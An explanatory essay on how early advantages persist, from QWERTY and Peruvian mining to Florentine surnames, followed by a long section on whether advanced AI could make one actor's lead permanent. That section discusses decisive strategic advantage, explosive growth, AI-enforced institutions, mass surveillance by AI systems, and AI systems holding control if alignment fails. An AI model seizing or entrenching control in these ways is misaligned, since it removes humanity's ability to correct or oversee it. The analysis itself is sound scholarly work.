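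A large early lead does not last when two competing technologies become less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when builders run out of good sites for dams. Buyers switch away from whichever technology gets too far ahead, and both keep a share of the market. Luck still affects which technology each buyer chooses, but it hardly affects the final shares.

Nobody in Arthur's model owns either technology. A patient owner of B who understood the model could offer each early buyer just enough of a discount to choose B, starting at about 2 and falling to nothing once B was 21 buyers ahead. Winning the whole market this way would cost about 21 in total. But an owner of A could use the same strategy, and the two might spend most of what the market was worth on outbidding each other. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published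 version of Arthur's paper, showed that buyers' expectations about what others will buy can also strengthen the tendency towards a single winner.

### The keyboard everyone learned

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of a lasting early advantage. Most English-language keyboards still use the QWERTY layout. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) explains that typing textbooks taught QWERTY and that anyone who had learned it could use another person's machine, so each sale made the next more likely. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936 and claimed it was much faster, but hardly anyone switched.

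If Dvorak was right, a worse standard won because it came first. His best evidence was a 1944 United States Navy test in which typists who retrained on his keyboard became up to 75 per cent faster, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and found serious faults in the test. The typists who practised on QWERTY were not comparable with those who learned Dvorak's layout. The Navy also measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first day to the last, but compared the QWERTY group's average over the first four days with its average over the last four. The second method shows a smaller gain for a typist who improves a lot in the first few days.

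A later government test by Earle Strong found no advantage for Dvorak's keyboard. Strong retrained a group of typists on it, who needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave a matched group extra practice on QWERTY while the Dvorak group continued training. *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes the study as carefully controlled, though Dvorak's supporters have called it biased too. The evidence that QWERTY won despite being worse is therefore weak.

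The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted about 150 years, but it gives nobody any noticeable influence because any company can make a QWERTY keyboard. A standard can be almost impossible to replace and still not be a position that anyone holds.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a technology would be better in the long run, somebody can patent it, borrow money and subsidise the first buyers. Markets should therefore avoid most foreseeable mistakes, and it seems unfair to call a mistake inefficient if nobody could have foreseen it. Pierson accepts much of this argument, but he replies that historians still want to explain the unforeseeable mistakes, and that many benefits of an early start go to a whole region, so no single investor can collect them. The argument also applies less well to political institutions such as constitutions, because nobody can patent them.

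### When the winners write the rules

Much of what reinforces a technology also reinforces a political party or a law. Parties are expensive to set up, their members learn how to run them, and people prefer to join one that they expect others to join. Pierson adds that a party that gets ahead can also change the rules it competes under, a source of reinforcement that Arthur's technologies lack.

Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 that used a poll tax and a literacy test to keep black citizens from voting. The people it excluded could not vote to repeal it, and as late as 1964 fewer than 7 per cent of the state's eligible black citizens were registered. The advantage this gave white voters lasted three-quarters of a century because almost nobody inside the state could undo it. Then Congress, whose members mostly came from other states, passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and by 1967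 about 60 per cent of eligible black citizens were registered.

Pierson thinks political advantages are usually harder to reverse than economic ones. Unlike an unhappy customer, who can go to another shop, an unhappy citizen still has to obey the law. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, so mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time. Politicians who face an election soon have little reason to support improvements that will come after they have left office. Many constitutions are also deliberately hard to amend.

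An advantage that keeps growing may also become harder to see. Two nearly equal sides fight in the open, but once one is much stronger, the other may stop fighting because it expects to lose. Observers are left with few conflicts to judge who has power. This worsens the problem Bachrach and Baratz raised about issues that never come to a vote.

### Nine red balls and three blue

Pierson uses a simple game called the Pólya urn to consider how well an early lead usually predicts the final result, which neither Arthur's model nor Mississippi's history shows. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

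The chance of two reds in the first two draws is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. This pattern continues. After n draws, the probability of having drawn exactly k reds is

[k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] × [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] = 1/(n + 1)

The first bracket is the probability of any particular order with k reds, and the second is the number of such orders. Since k cancels out, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. So before the first draw, every long-run share of red is also equally likely.

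Now suppose that eight of the first ten draws are red. The urn then holds nine red balls and three blue, and the expected long-run share of red is 9/12, or 75 per cent. This equals the present share because the next draw is three times as likely to be red as blue, but a blue draw would lower red's share by three times as much as a red draw would raise it. Blue still has about a 3 per cent chance of ending up with more than half the balls.

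The shares soon settle. The first draw moves the share of red by about 17 percentage points, while a draw from an urn with 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a point. But Page points out that the order of past draws doesn't affect later ones, because eight reds followed by two blues leave the same mix of balls in the urn as two blues followed by eight reds.

The urn is like real competition in that early luck can have a permanent effect and a large share doesn't prove merit, but it is a poor guide in other ways. Red's expected share stays at 75 per cent, whereas the leader in Arthur's market eventually gets every new buyer. Nobody can remove a ball or add a green one, but real firms go bankrupt and new rivals appear. Neither colour is better than the other, but real competitors can differ. Page thinks that steam, electric and petrol cars all benefited from growing use around 1900,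 but that petrol cars benefited so much more that they would have won however often history was rerun. Nobody can check this, but an advantage can clearly reinforce itself even when luck didn't decide who got it.

Even a small chance of reversal matters over long periods. Suppose two families compete for power, and whichever is out of power has a 2 per cent chance each year of displacing the other. The family that rules today has about a 51 per cent chance of being in power a hundred years from now, barely higher than its rival's. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, today's rulers have a 91 per cent chance of being in power a hundred years from now, but only a 57 per cent chance a thousand years from now.

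According to a theorem that Page uses, the starting point of a process eventually makes no difference to how often each state occurs if the process has a finite number of possible states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other. An early advantage can last forever only if at least one of these conditions fails. A ruler might change the rules, for example, or block every route back to earlier states, which some people think advanced AI could make possible.

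### Miners, merchants and veterans

From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the *mita*, the Spanish authorities in the Andes made communities in one area send a seventh of their adult men each year to work in silver and mercury mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares places just inside the boundary of this area with places just outside it. The comparison works only if the two sides were otherwise similar, so Dell used a stretch of the boundary where, according to MIT News, the towns on both sides grew the same crops and had the same ethnic composition.

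Dell found that household consumption is now about 25 per cent lower inside the old boundary, and that the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher. She traces the difference mainly to landownership and public services. The *mita* districts had fewer large landowners and less schooling, and today they have poorer road connections and more subsistence farmers. The districts with fewer large landowners did worse, perhaps because landowners who wanted to sell their crops pressed for roads. This contradicts the usual view that large landowners are to blame for poverty in Latin America.

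Early advantages can last for centuries. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2020) matched surnames in Florence's 1427 tax records with those of people who paid tax there in 2011. The elasticity of 2011 earnings with respect to 1427 earnings was about 0.04. So if people with one surname earned ten times as much as people with another in 1427, we would expect their namesakes to earn about 10 per cent more in 2011. The link was stronger for wealth, and some families remained unusually common in certain elite occupations.

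Ten per cent after six centuries is far more than most economists would have expected. Stone Centre's *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* gives the elasticity between fathers' and sons' earnings as less than 0.2 in Scandinavia and almost 0.5 in Italy. At 0.5 per generation, less than a millionth of an advantage would remain after twenty generations. For 0.04 of it to remain, each generation must keep about 85 per cent of what the previous one had. Perhaps one man's earnings are a poor measure of his family's standing, since a rich family with one unlucky son still has its house, its friends and its other sons.

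People with the same surname aren't always related, and families that died out or left Florence don't appear in the 2011 records. Barone and Mocetti tried to allow for unreliable matches and got similar results. Their figures describe money and jobs, but political power had a different history. The Medici stopped ruling Florence in 1737, when the family's last grand duke died without children.

Large membership organisations give a better idea of how often an early advantage disappears. Theda Skocpol looked for every voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of Americans, or half that for associations open to only one sex, and found 58. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it in the late 1990s. The other 30 had fallen below it, even though all 40 had once been unusually successful. Pierson nevertheless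 cites these figures as evidence of persistence, and notes that some groups below the threshold were still large.

The Grand Army of the Republic, an association of Union veterans of the Civil War, lost its influence because it could not replace members who died. In 1890 it had about 400,000 members, and its lobbying helped to win them costly pensions. But it admitted only men who had served in that war, so it ended when its last member died in 1956.

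### Villages that resemble their neighbours

Dell's study is one of many that link present differences between places to events centuries ago. The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many of these findings reflect the ordinary similarity of neighbouring places rather than the effect of history. Researchers usually judge such a link by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how far chance might have moved the estimate. If the observations are independent and there is no real effect, the t-statistic is above 2 or below -2 only about 5 per cent of the time.

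But villages aren't independent. If 100 villages lie in ten valleys, and the villages in each valley are almost identical, a researcher who treats them as 100 separate observations has only about ten. Her standard error should be about three times as large, so a t-statistic of 5, which looks like very strong evidence, should be about 1.6.

In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable in each with random numbers, generated so that nearby places got similar values. These numbers often explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history had. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly then applied three fairly basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

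A stricter significance threshold would help, but it might have to be very strict. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) ran simulations with no real effect and still got t-statistics above 2 in 38 per cent of cases. In an example from Kelly's *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, a result needed a t-statistic of about 6 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

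The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth defends the literature in *Persistence*. He accepts that some researchers have credited the wrong cause or tried many analyses and published the one that worked. But he questions whether the recent criticisms are valid, and concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should now study when it breaks down. One difficulty for the critics is that a check for geographical trends can remove a real effect. If a king plundered the north of his country and that region stayed poor, a researcher who first subtracts the difference between north and south will find that the plunder had no effect.

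Dell's design avoids part of the problem, because places on either side of a boundary share most of their geography. But places on the same side still resemble their neighbours, and Conley and Kelly discuss her study, so her figure of 25 per cent is probably less certain than it looks. The criticism hardly affects Barone and Mocetti, who compared families within a single city. It seems likely that early events sometimes affect places for centuries, but that the published estimates are often too large.

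### What a lasting effect must show

Irene Triplett, the last person to receive a pension from the American Civil War, died in May 2020. Her father had fought in the war, and the government had been paying her $73.13 a month. The veterans' campaign for pensions therefore still had an effect 155 years after the war ended, but nobody would call it influence over the long run.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer three terms that help to separate such cases. They consider an action that brings about some state of affairs. Its significance is the average value that this state adds per year, its persistence is how long the state lasts, and its contingency is the share of that time for which the state would not have existed without the action. The action's total effect is

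change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose an official introduces a rule that is worth 10 a year and lasts a century. If somebody else would have introduced it ten years later, the contingency is 0.1 and she has added only 100. A smaller reform, worth 3 a year for a century, adds 300 if nobody else would have introduced it.

The same three terms work for influence if we ask how much an outcome changed, regardless of whether it changed for the better. Contingency is then close to Dahl's test of power, which compares what happens if someone acts with what happens if they don't. The gold found at Sutter's Mill in 1848 brought a rush of settlers to California, but Page suspects that California would be the most populous American state even without the gold. If so, the discovery had less contingency than its fame suggests. The QWERTY layout has persisted, and another could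 easily have won, but its significance is small if the alternatives are about equally fast.

The *mita* may have had all three, if Dell's estimate is roughly right. But nobody directed its lasting effect. The officials who ran it wanted silver, and there is no sign that they cared how much people in those districts would consume two centuries after it ended. The Florentine merchants of 1427 came a little closer to directing theirs, since most of them presumably wanted their descendants to be rich, though they had no say in what those descendants would do with the money.

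At the constitutional convention of 1787, delegates from the small American states demanded equal votes in the Senate. They won by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, so a single state's vote could have changed the result. The constitution says that no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. Equal representation has lasted more than two centuries, and it also benefits small states that did not exist in 1787. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

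## Whether advanced AI could make one actor's lead permanent

Wyoming keeps its two senators only as long as Americans obey their constitution. A later generation could abolish it, and a foreign conqueror could ignore it. Some writers think advanced AI could remove both dangers, because machines that never age would enforce an institution's rules and nobody outside the institution would be strong enough to interfere. If they are right, an actor with a large enough lead could keep that lead for millions of years.

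Most of the arguments that advanced AI could make one actor's lead permanent start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The arguments involve two separate claims, that AGI could put one actor far ahead of all others and that it could keep that actor there.

### Two routes to domination

In 2014, Bostrom called a big enough lead a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages that would let an actor achieve "complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it.

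One way a country might make its lead permanent is by developing weapons that could defeat everyone else, for instance by destroying their nuclear missiles before launch. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that, over the last century or so, a lead of twenty to forty years in military technology would have let a small country beat a large one. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of progress at the earlier pace.

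The other route is economic. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until everyone else produced almost nothing by comparison, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and doesn't address whether other countries would go to war to prevent this.

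### When larger economies grow faster

Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same shares of world output. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern because it would let an economy turn output into labour. Robots and computer chips would do the work, so more output would pay for more workers, who would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, the growth rate equals the economy's size Y:

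dY/dt = Y × Y, so Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − Y₀t)

Suppose two economies start at 2 and 1. At time 0.45 the first has reached 20 and the second only 1.82, so the leader's share has risen from 67 to 92 per cent. (At time 0.5 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so no real economy could follow it for long.)

Trade among the other economies can reverse this result. Suppose the leader still starts at 2 but faces three economies of size 1. If none of them trade, the leader's share rises from 40 per cent to 79 per cent by time 0.45. But if the other three trade so freely that they grow like a single economy of size 3, they reach 30 by time 0.3, while the leader reaches only 5 and its share falls to 14 per cent. If the rest of the world trades this freely, the leader can therefore outgrow it only if it starts with more than half of world output.

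The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise that share above half, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter cannot grow eightfold, so he presumably means that US output would grow eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so an alliance could meet the condition without such a rise.

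All this depends on growth speeding up. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models and finds that machines that can build more machines would raise the growth rate dramatically. For growth to accelerate, machines would also have to do the research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth follow almost trivially from their assumptions about returns. Suppose an economy of size Y adds Y^α to itself in each unit of time. α is 2 in the example above, and 1 when the growth rate is constant. If α is 0.9, the larger economy grows slightly more slowly than the smaller one, and its share falls from 67 to 59 per cent by the time the smaller one has grown a thousandfold.

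Nobody has measured α for an economy that machines run, and a fairly small change in α makes the gap narrow instead of widen.

### Robots that build robots

Writers on AI use the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, no longer limited by human labour. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that robots able to replace workers would earn enough in six months to double their number, based on a price of about $100,000 for the best humanoid robots. Duckweed can double its mass in under two days, which suggests that much faster growth is physically possible, although duckweed doesn't have to build infrastructure such as power stations.

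In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) made a more detailed estimate using US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that if robots replaced the workers and the economy put all its output into expanding itself, production would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, production would double every 20 months.

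Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. A $30,000 robot that works 24 hours a day and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

These rates describe an economy that already has robots. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years because the machine tools for making robots are scarce. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models investors who divert a fixed fraction of ordinary output into a fully automated sector, and finds that the fraction does not affect the sector's long-run growth rate. So a country that invested half as much as an equally large rival would have half as many robots at any given date, and so be one doubling behind.

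Some changes would speed up growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* points out that a mine without miners doesn't need lunches, driver's cabs or a payroll department. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, but thinks it may be able to double in weeks near the limits of technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and MacAskill discuss three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves, and the last phase relies on atomically precise manufacturing.

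Materials would slow growth somewhat. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several times over, and an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. He thinks other minerals matter less because mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive ore would add little to total costs. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* objected that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers could use less of both, but electronics need some gold.

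The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth gradually, without an explosion. In their model, output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and only 19 per cent higher in 2060, because the tasks that people still do become "weak links" that hold back everything else. They call these numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, they could all move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. The two forecasts differ so much largely because Binder starts with AI that can do nearly everything, while Jones and Tonetti model how gradually AI might reach that point.

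Binder also says that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output doubles its production every year for two years while everyone else's stays flat. It then produces 100 units to their 75, or 57 per cent of the total. Once the others start doubling every year too, its share stays at 57 per cent. An industrial explosion with a steady growth rate could therefore give a leader more than half of world output, but reaching 99 per cent would require accelerating growth.

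### How quickly others can copy

The leader has to invent each new technology, while followers can copy it. To add copying to the earlier example, let L be the leader's output and F the follower's, and suppose

dF/dt = F × (F + c(L − F))

The number c says how much of the difference in growth rates the follower makes up by copying. At 0 it copies nothing, and at 1 it grows as fast as the leader. Above 1 it grows faster, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century when they adopted technology that other countries had already developed. If the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, then at time 0.45, when the leader has reached 20, the results are:

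| c | Follower's output | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 81% |
| 1 | 10 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 15.2 | 57% |

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his argument is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. They can buy a robot and take it apart, and if a company sells access to its AI, they can train their own systems on its answers. Even an announcement can help them. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of its performance.

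The leading country's companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI firms could earn a great deal by directing workers in German factories, for example. The first advanced robots might well be built there too. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which might come from a small group that had used AI to seize the state, or from democracies that wanted to keep authoritarian countries behind.

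For AI itself, we can measure how long copying takes today by how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

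Open-weight models lag further behind on some skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for a later model. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private ones and concludes that they do so by almost a factor of two.

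Leads among the closed models have also been short. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that first place on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026 and was held for a median of about seven weeks.

So copying is fast at present, at least for AI models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An open model also spreads because its developer gives it away, and a developer who thought the model could win control of the world would presumably not release it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one of the best open models needs 64 or more specialised chips in the recommended set-up, so most people who download it can't run it.

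Kokotajlo thinks a lead of a few months could still be enough. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, engineers working at human speed would still need months to take apart a product and copy it, and by then the copy would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once no human employees knew the secrets.

Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind, so the leader has twice as much. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the lag stays at four months, the leader has 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, the leader still has only twice as much. Davidson expected the lag to shrink because followers would have AI to help them copy. Kokotajlo answered that their AI would be months out of date when a month mattered most.

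Davidson accepted that a leader could outgrow the world if it got more than half of the useful physical capital within about six months of the rapid improvement in AI. He doubted that factories could multiply fast enough that early. We can't tell from how far rivals lag behind the leader today whether a lead could become permanent, because people still direct most of the research on both sides.

### Suppliers, blockades and missiles

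No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on firms in several countries. Davidson grants that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its previous output in about 19 months.

This works only if the break hurts both sides equally. If a leader with 60 per cent of total output lost two-thirds of its share and the rest lost half of theirs, each side would be left with 20 per cent of the original total. The rest might well lose proportionally less than the leader, since they would have more countries to trade with. A supplier such as ASML could also hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with whoever was in second place. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could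 get around such a company by hacking it or by paying its suppliers and staff to switch sides.

He makes an exception for attack and for a very tight blockade, though he thinks even a blockade might fail if the leader already had enough factories and raw materials to expand without imports. Attack seems the more serious problem. A country with 90 per cent of world output can still lose its largest cities to a country with 2 per cent that has working nuclear missiles. An economic lead would therefore not be a decisive strategic advantage until the leader had used some of it to build missile defences.

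A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to strike first, or at least to threaten to. It would also have reasons to wait, because early on nobody could be sure that the lead would become decisive, and a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both sides. But if it waited until the danger was obvious, its missiles might no longer get through.

An alliance might also hesitate to cut off outsiders because its members could foresee that some members might later be cut off themselves. If 51 people out of 100 can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure members, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

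Davidson also considers a single company that has the only advanced AI in the world and $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. After nine doublings, the company would have $512 trillion. To reach that during a nine-month monopoly on AI, its factories would have to double every month, and its government would have to let it build an industrial base large enough to arm a superpower. Davidson calls this plausible but unlikely.

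Even a country that outgrew the rest might later lose its lead, because its growth would slow once it had made nearly every possible discovery, and the others could then catch up. Claiming resources in space could prevent this, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, its share of output wouldn't rise, but rivals could no longer catch up by learning what it knew, because they would need sunlight and land that it already owned.

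### An institution that can't forget

A country that owned most of the solar system for ever could still change its goals for using it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to prevent such changes as well. They call a feature of the world locked in if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before some date and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. They claim that an institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance could feasibly keep both its power and its goals, but they mostly leave aside how likely this is.

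The institution first has to preserve its goals. Writing does this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of nuclear weapons. But an institution could store a whole mind, artificial or copied from a human brain, and ask it new questions. To guard against damage, it could keep several copies and use the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

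A dominant institution would also need loyal AI systems to staff it. Researchers don't yet know how to ensure that an advanced AI system has the goals its makers intend, a difficulty called the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would face an easier version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough to do its work, and because it could ban more capable systems that it didn't trust, it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

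Even loyal systems might change as they learn, so for important decisions the institution could restart the original mind from storage and tell it only what it needed to know. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The institution could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they agreed.

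Majority votes among copies of an AI system remove random errors but not shared ones, because an argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could keep its systems from encountering such arguments, or even end philosophy and the development of new technology. They hope few would choose this bleak solution, but it would probably work.

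Natural disasters are a smaller threat. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Machines should have better odds, because the worst natural disasters kill mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power.

The remaining threat to the institution is rebellion, which it could in principle guard against by assigning one AI system to watch each person all day. In 2022, renting hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people for a year would have cost about $700 trillion, or some seven times what the world produced. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues expect both cheaper computing and a much richer world,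 and they think much lighter surveillance might be enough.

They are more confident about storing goals and defending the institution than about alignment and drift. They are most confident that the institution could last a few million years on Earth, because a society willing to stop changing could manage that. They put the chance that it could feasibly last a trillion years at 20 per cent or more.

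### Ten years, then twenty

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses their argument to answer the view that the effects of almost anything we do now will eventually disappear. History supports this view, since empires and religions have constantly risen and fallen. He replies that history could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball comes to rest after an unpredictable spin.

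Some of the mechanisms he lists would give the people in charge more control over what comes after them. They might live forever or make copies of themselves. With this technology, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could also design their successors, so a dictator could have subjects who sincerely approved of him and hardly needed watching. A religious zealot could alter his own mind so that no evidence would ever shake his faith.

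Other mechanisms would remove sources of disruption. Inventions have often weakened those in power, but they would stop doing so once there was little left to invent. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and even without a world government, strong defences could protect each group's share. MacAskill thinks star systems may be easy to defend. If so, a group that got 30 per cent of them when settlement began could hold them indefinitely, whether it had won them in a race, bought them at auction or received them under a treaty.

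An actor could gain permanent control without having the technology for it at the start. A government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to find a way to last another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The government's chance of keeping power for ever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, the government has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which add up to 10,230 years, and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk halves with each stage, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the government's chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent. MacAskill gives reasons why the risk might keep falling, such as better forecasting and fewer surprises, but a government that can see only ten years ahead can't check this in advance.

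He isn't confident that any of these things will happen, but he expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) in how good the future will be. He expects most of that third to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### What engineers can't settle

Engineers could in principle test some of the premises in these arguments, while others depend on what governments and voters decide to do.

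| Premise | Kind | Main reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can do nearly all work | Technical | A few slow tasks may hold back the rest |
| Larger economies grow faster | Technical | Returns may diminish |
| Rivals can't copy fast enough | Both | Firms want to sell, and rivals have AI too |
| Nobody stops the leader in time | Political | Rivals have missiles and control some supplies |
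| AI systems keep the goals they started with | Technical | Alignment is an unsolved problem |
| The leader wants to fix its goals for good | Political | Rulers may want to be able to change their minds |

If alignment fails, control could still become permanent, but AI systems would hold it. Finnveden and colleagues think this is more likely than a return to ordinary politics.

The case for permanence also assumes an institution that is already dominant. Such an institution can ban rival AI systems and spend decades on tests, but an actor still competing for the lead can't do either, and might have to rely on systems whose goals it couldn't be sure of. Concentrating power also creates a new weakness: a hack that would cause local trouble in a divided world might bring down everything in a united one. Finnveden and colleagues name this as their main uncertainty about defending the institution.

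Historical evidence is mixed on how much immortality would entrench rulers. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that the deaths of leaders were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators who are removed by force are removed by their own colleagues, so soldiers who could not rebel would help them much more than living for ever.

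The last premise in the table may be the weakest. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they themselves could never change. People who think for long enough may also end up with similar values, in which case it would matter less who had won. MacAskill answers that rulers don't have to decide on permanence all at once. A ruler who has secured power for the next ten years usually sees a good reason to secure ten more, if only because he fears who might replace him.

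Permanence also doesn't require a single winner. Two countries with little trust in each other could jointly build AI systems to enforce a treaty, provided each could inspect the systems and confirm what they would do. Such a treaty could prevent a war, but it could also bind later generations long after the reasons for signing it had been forgotten.
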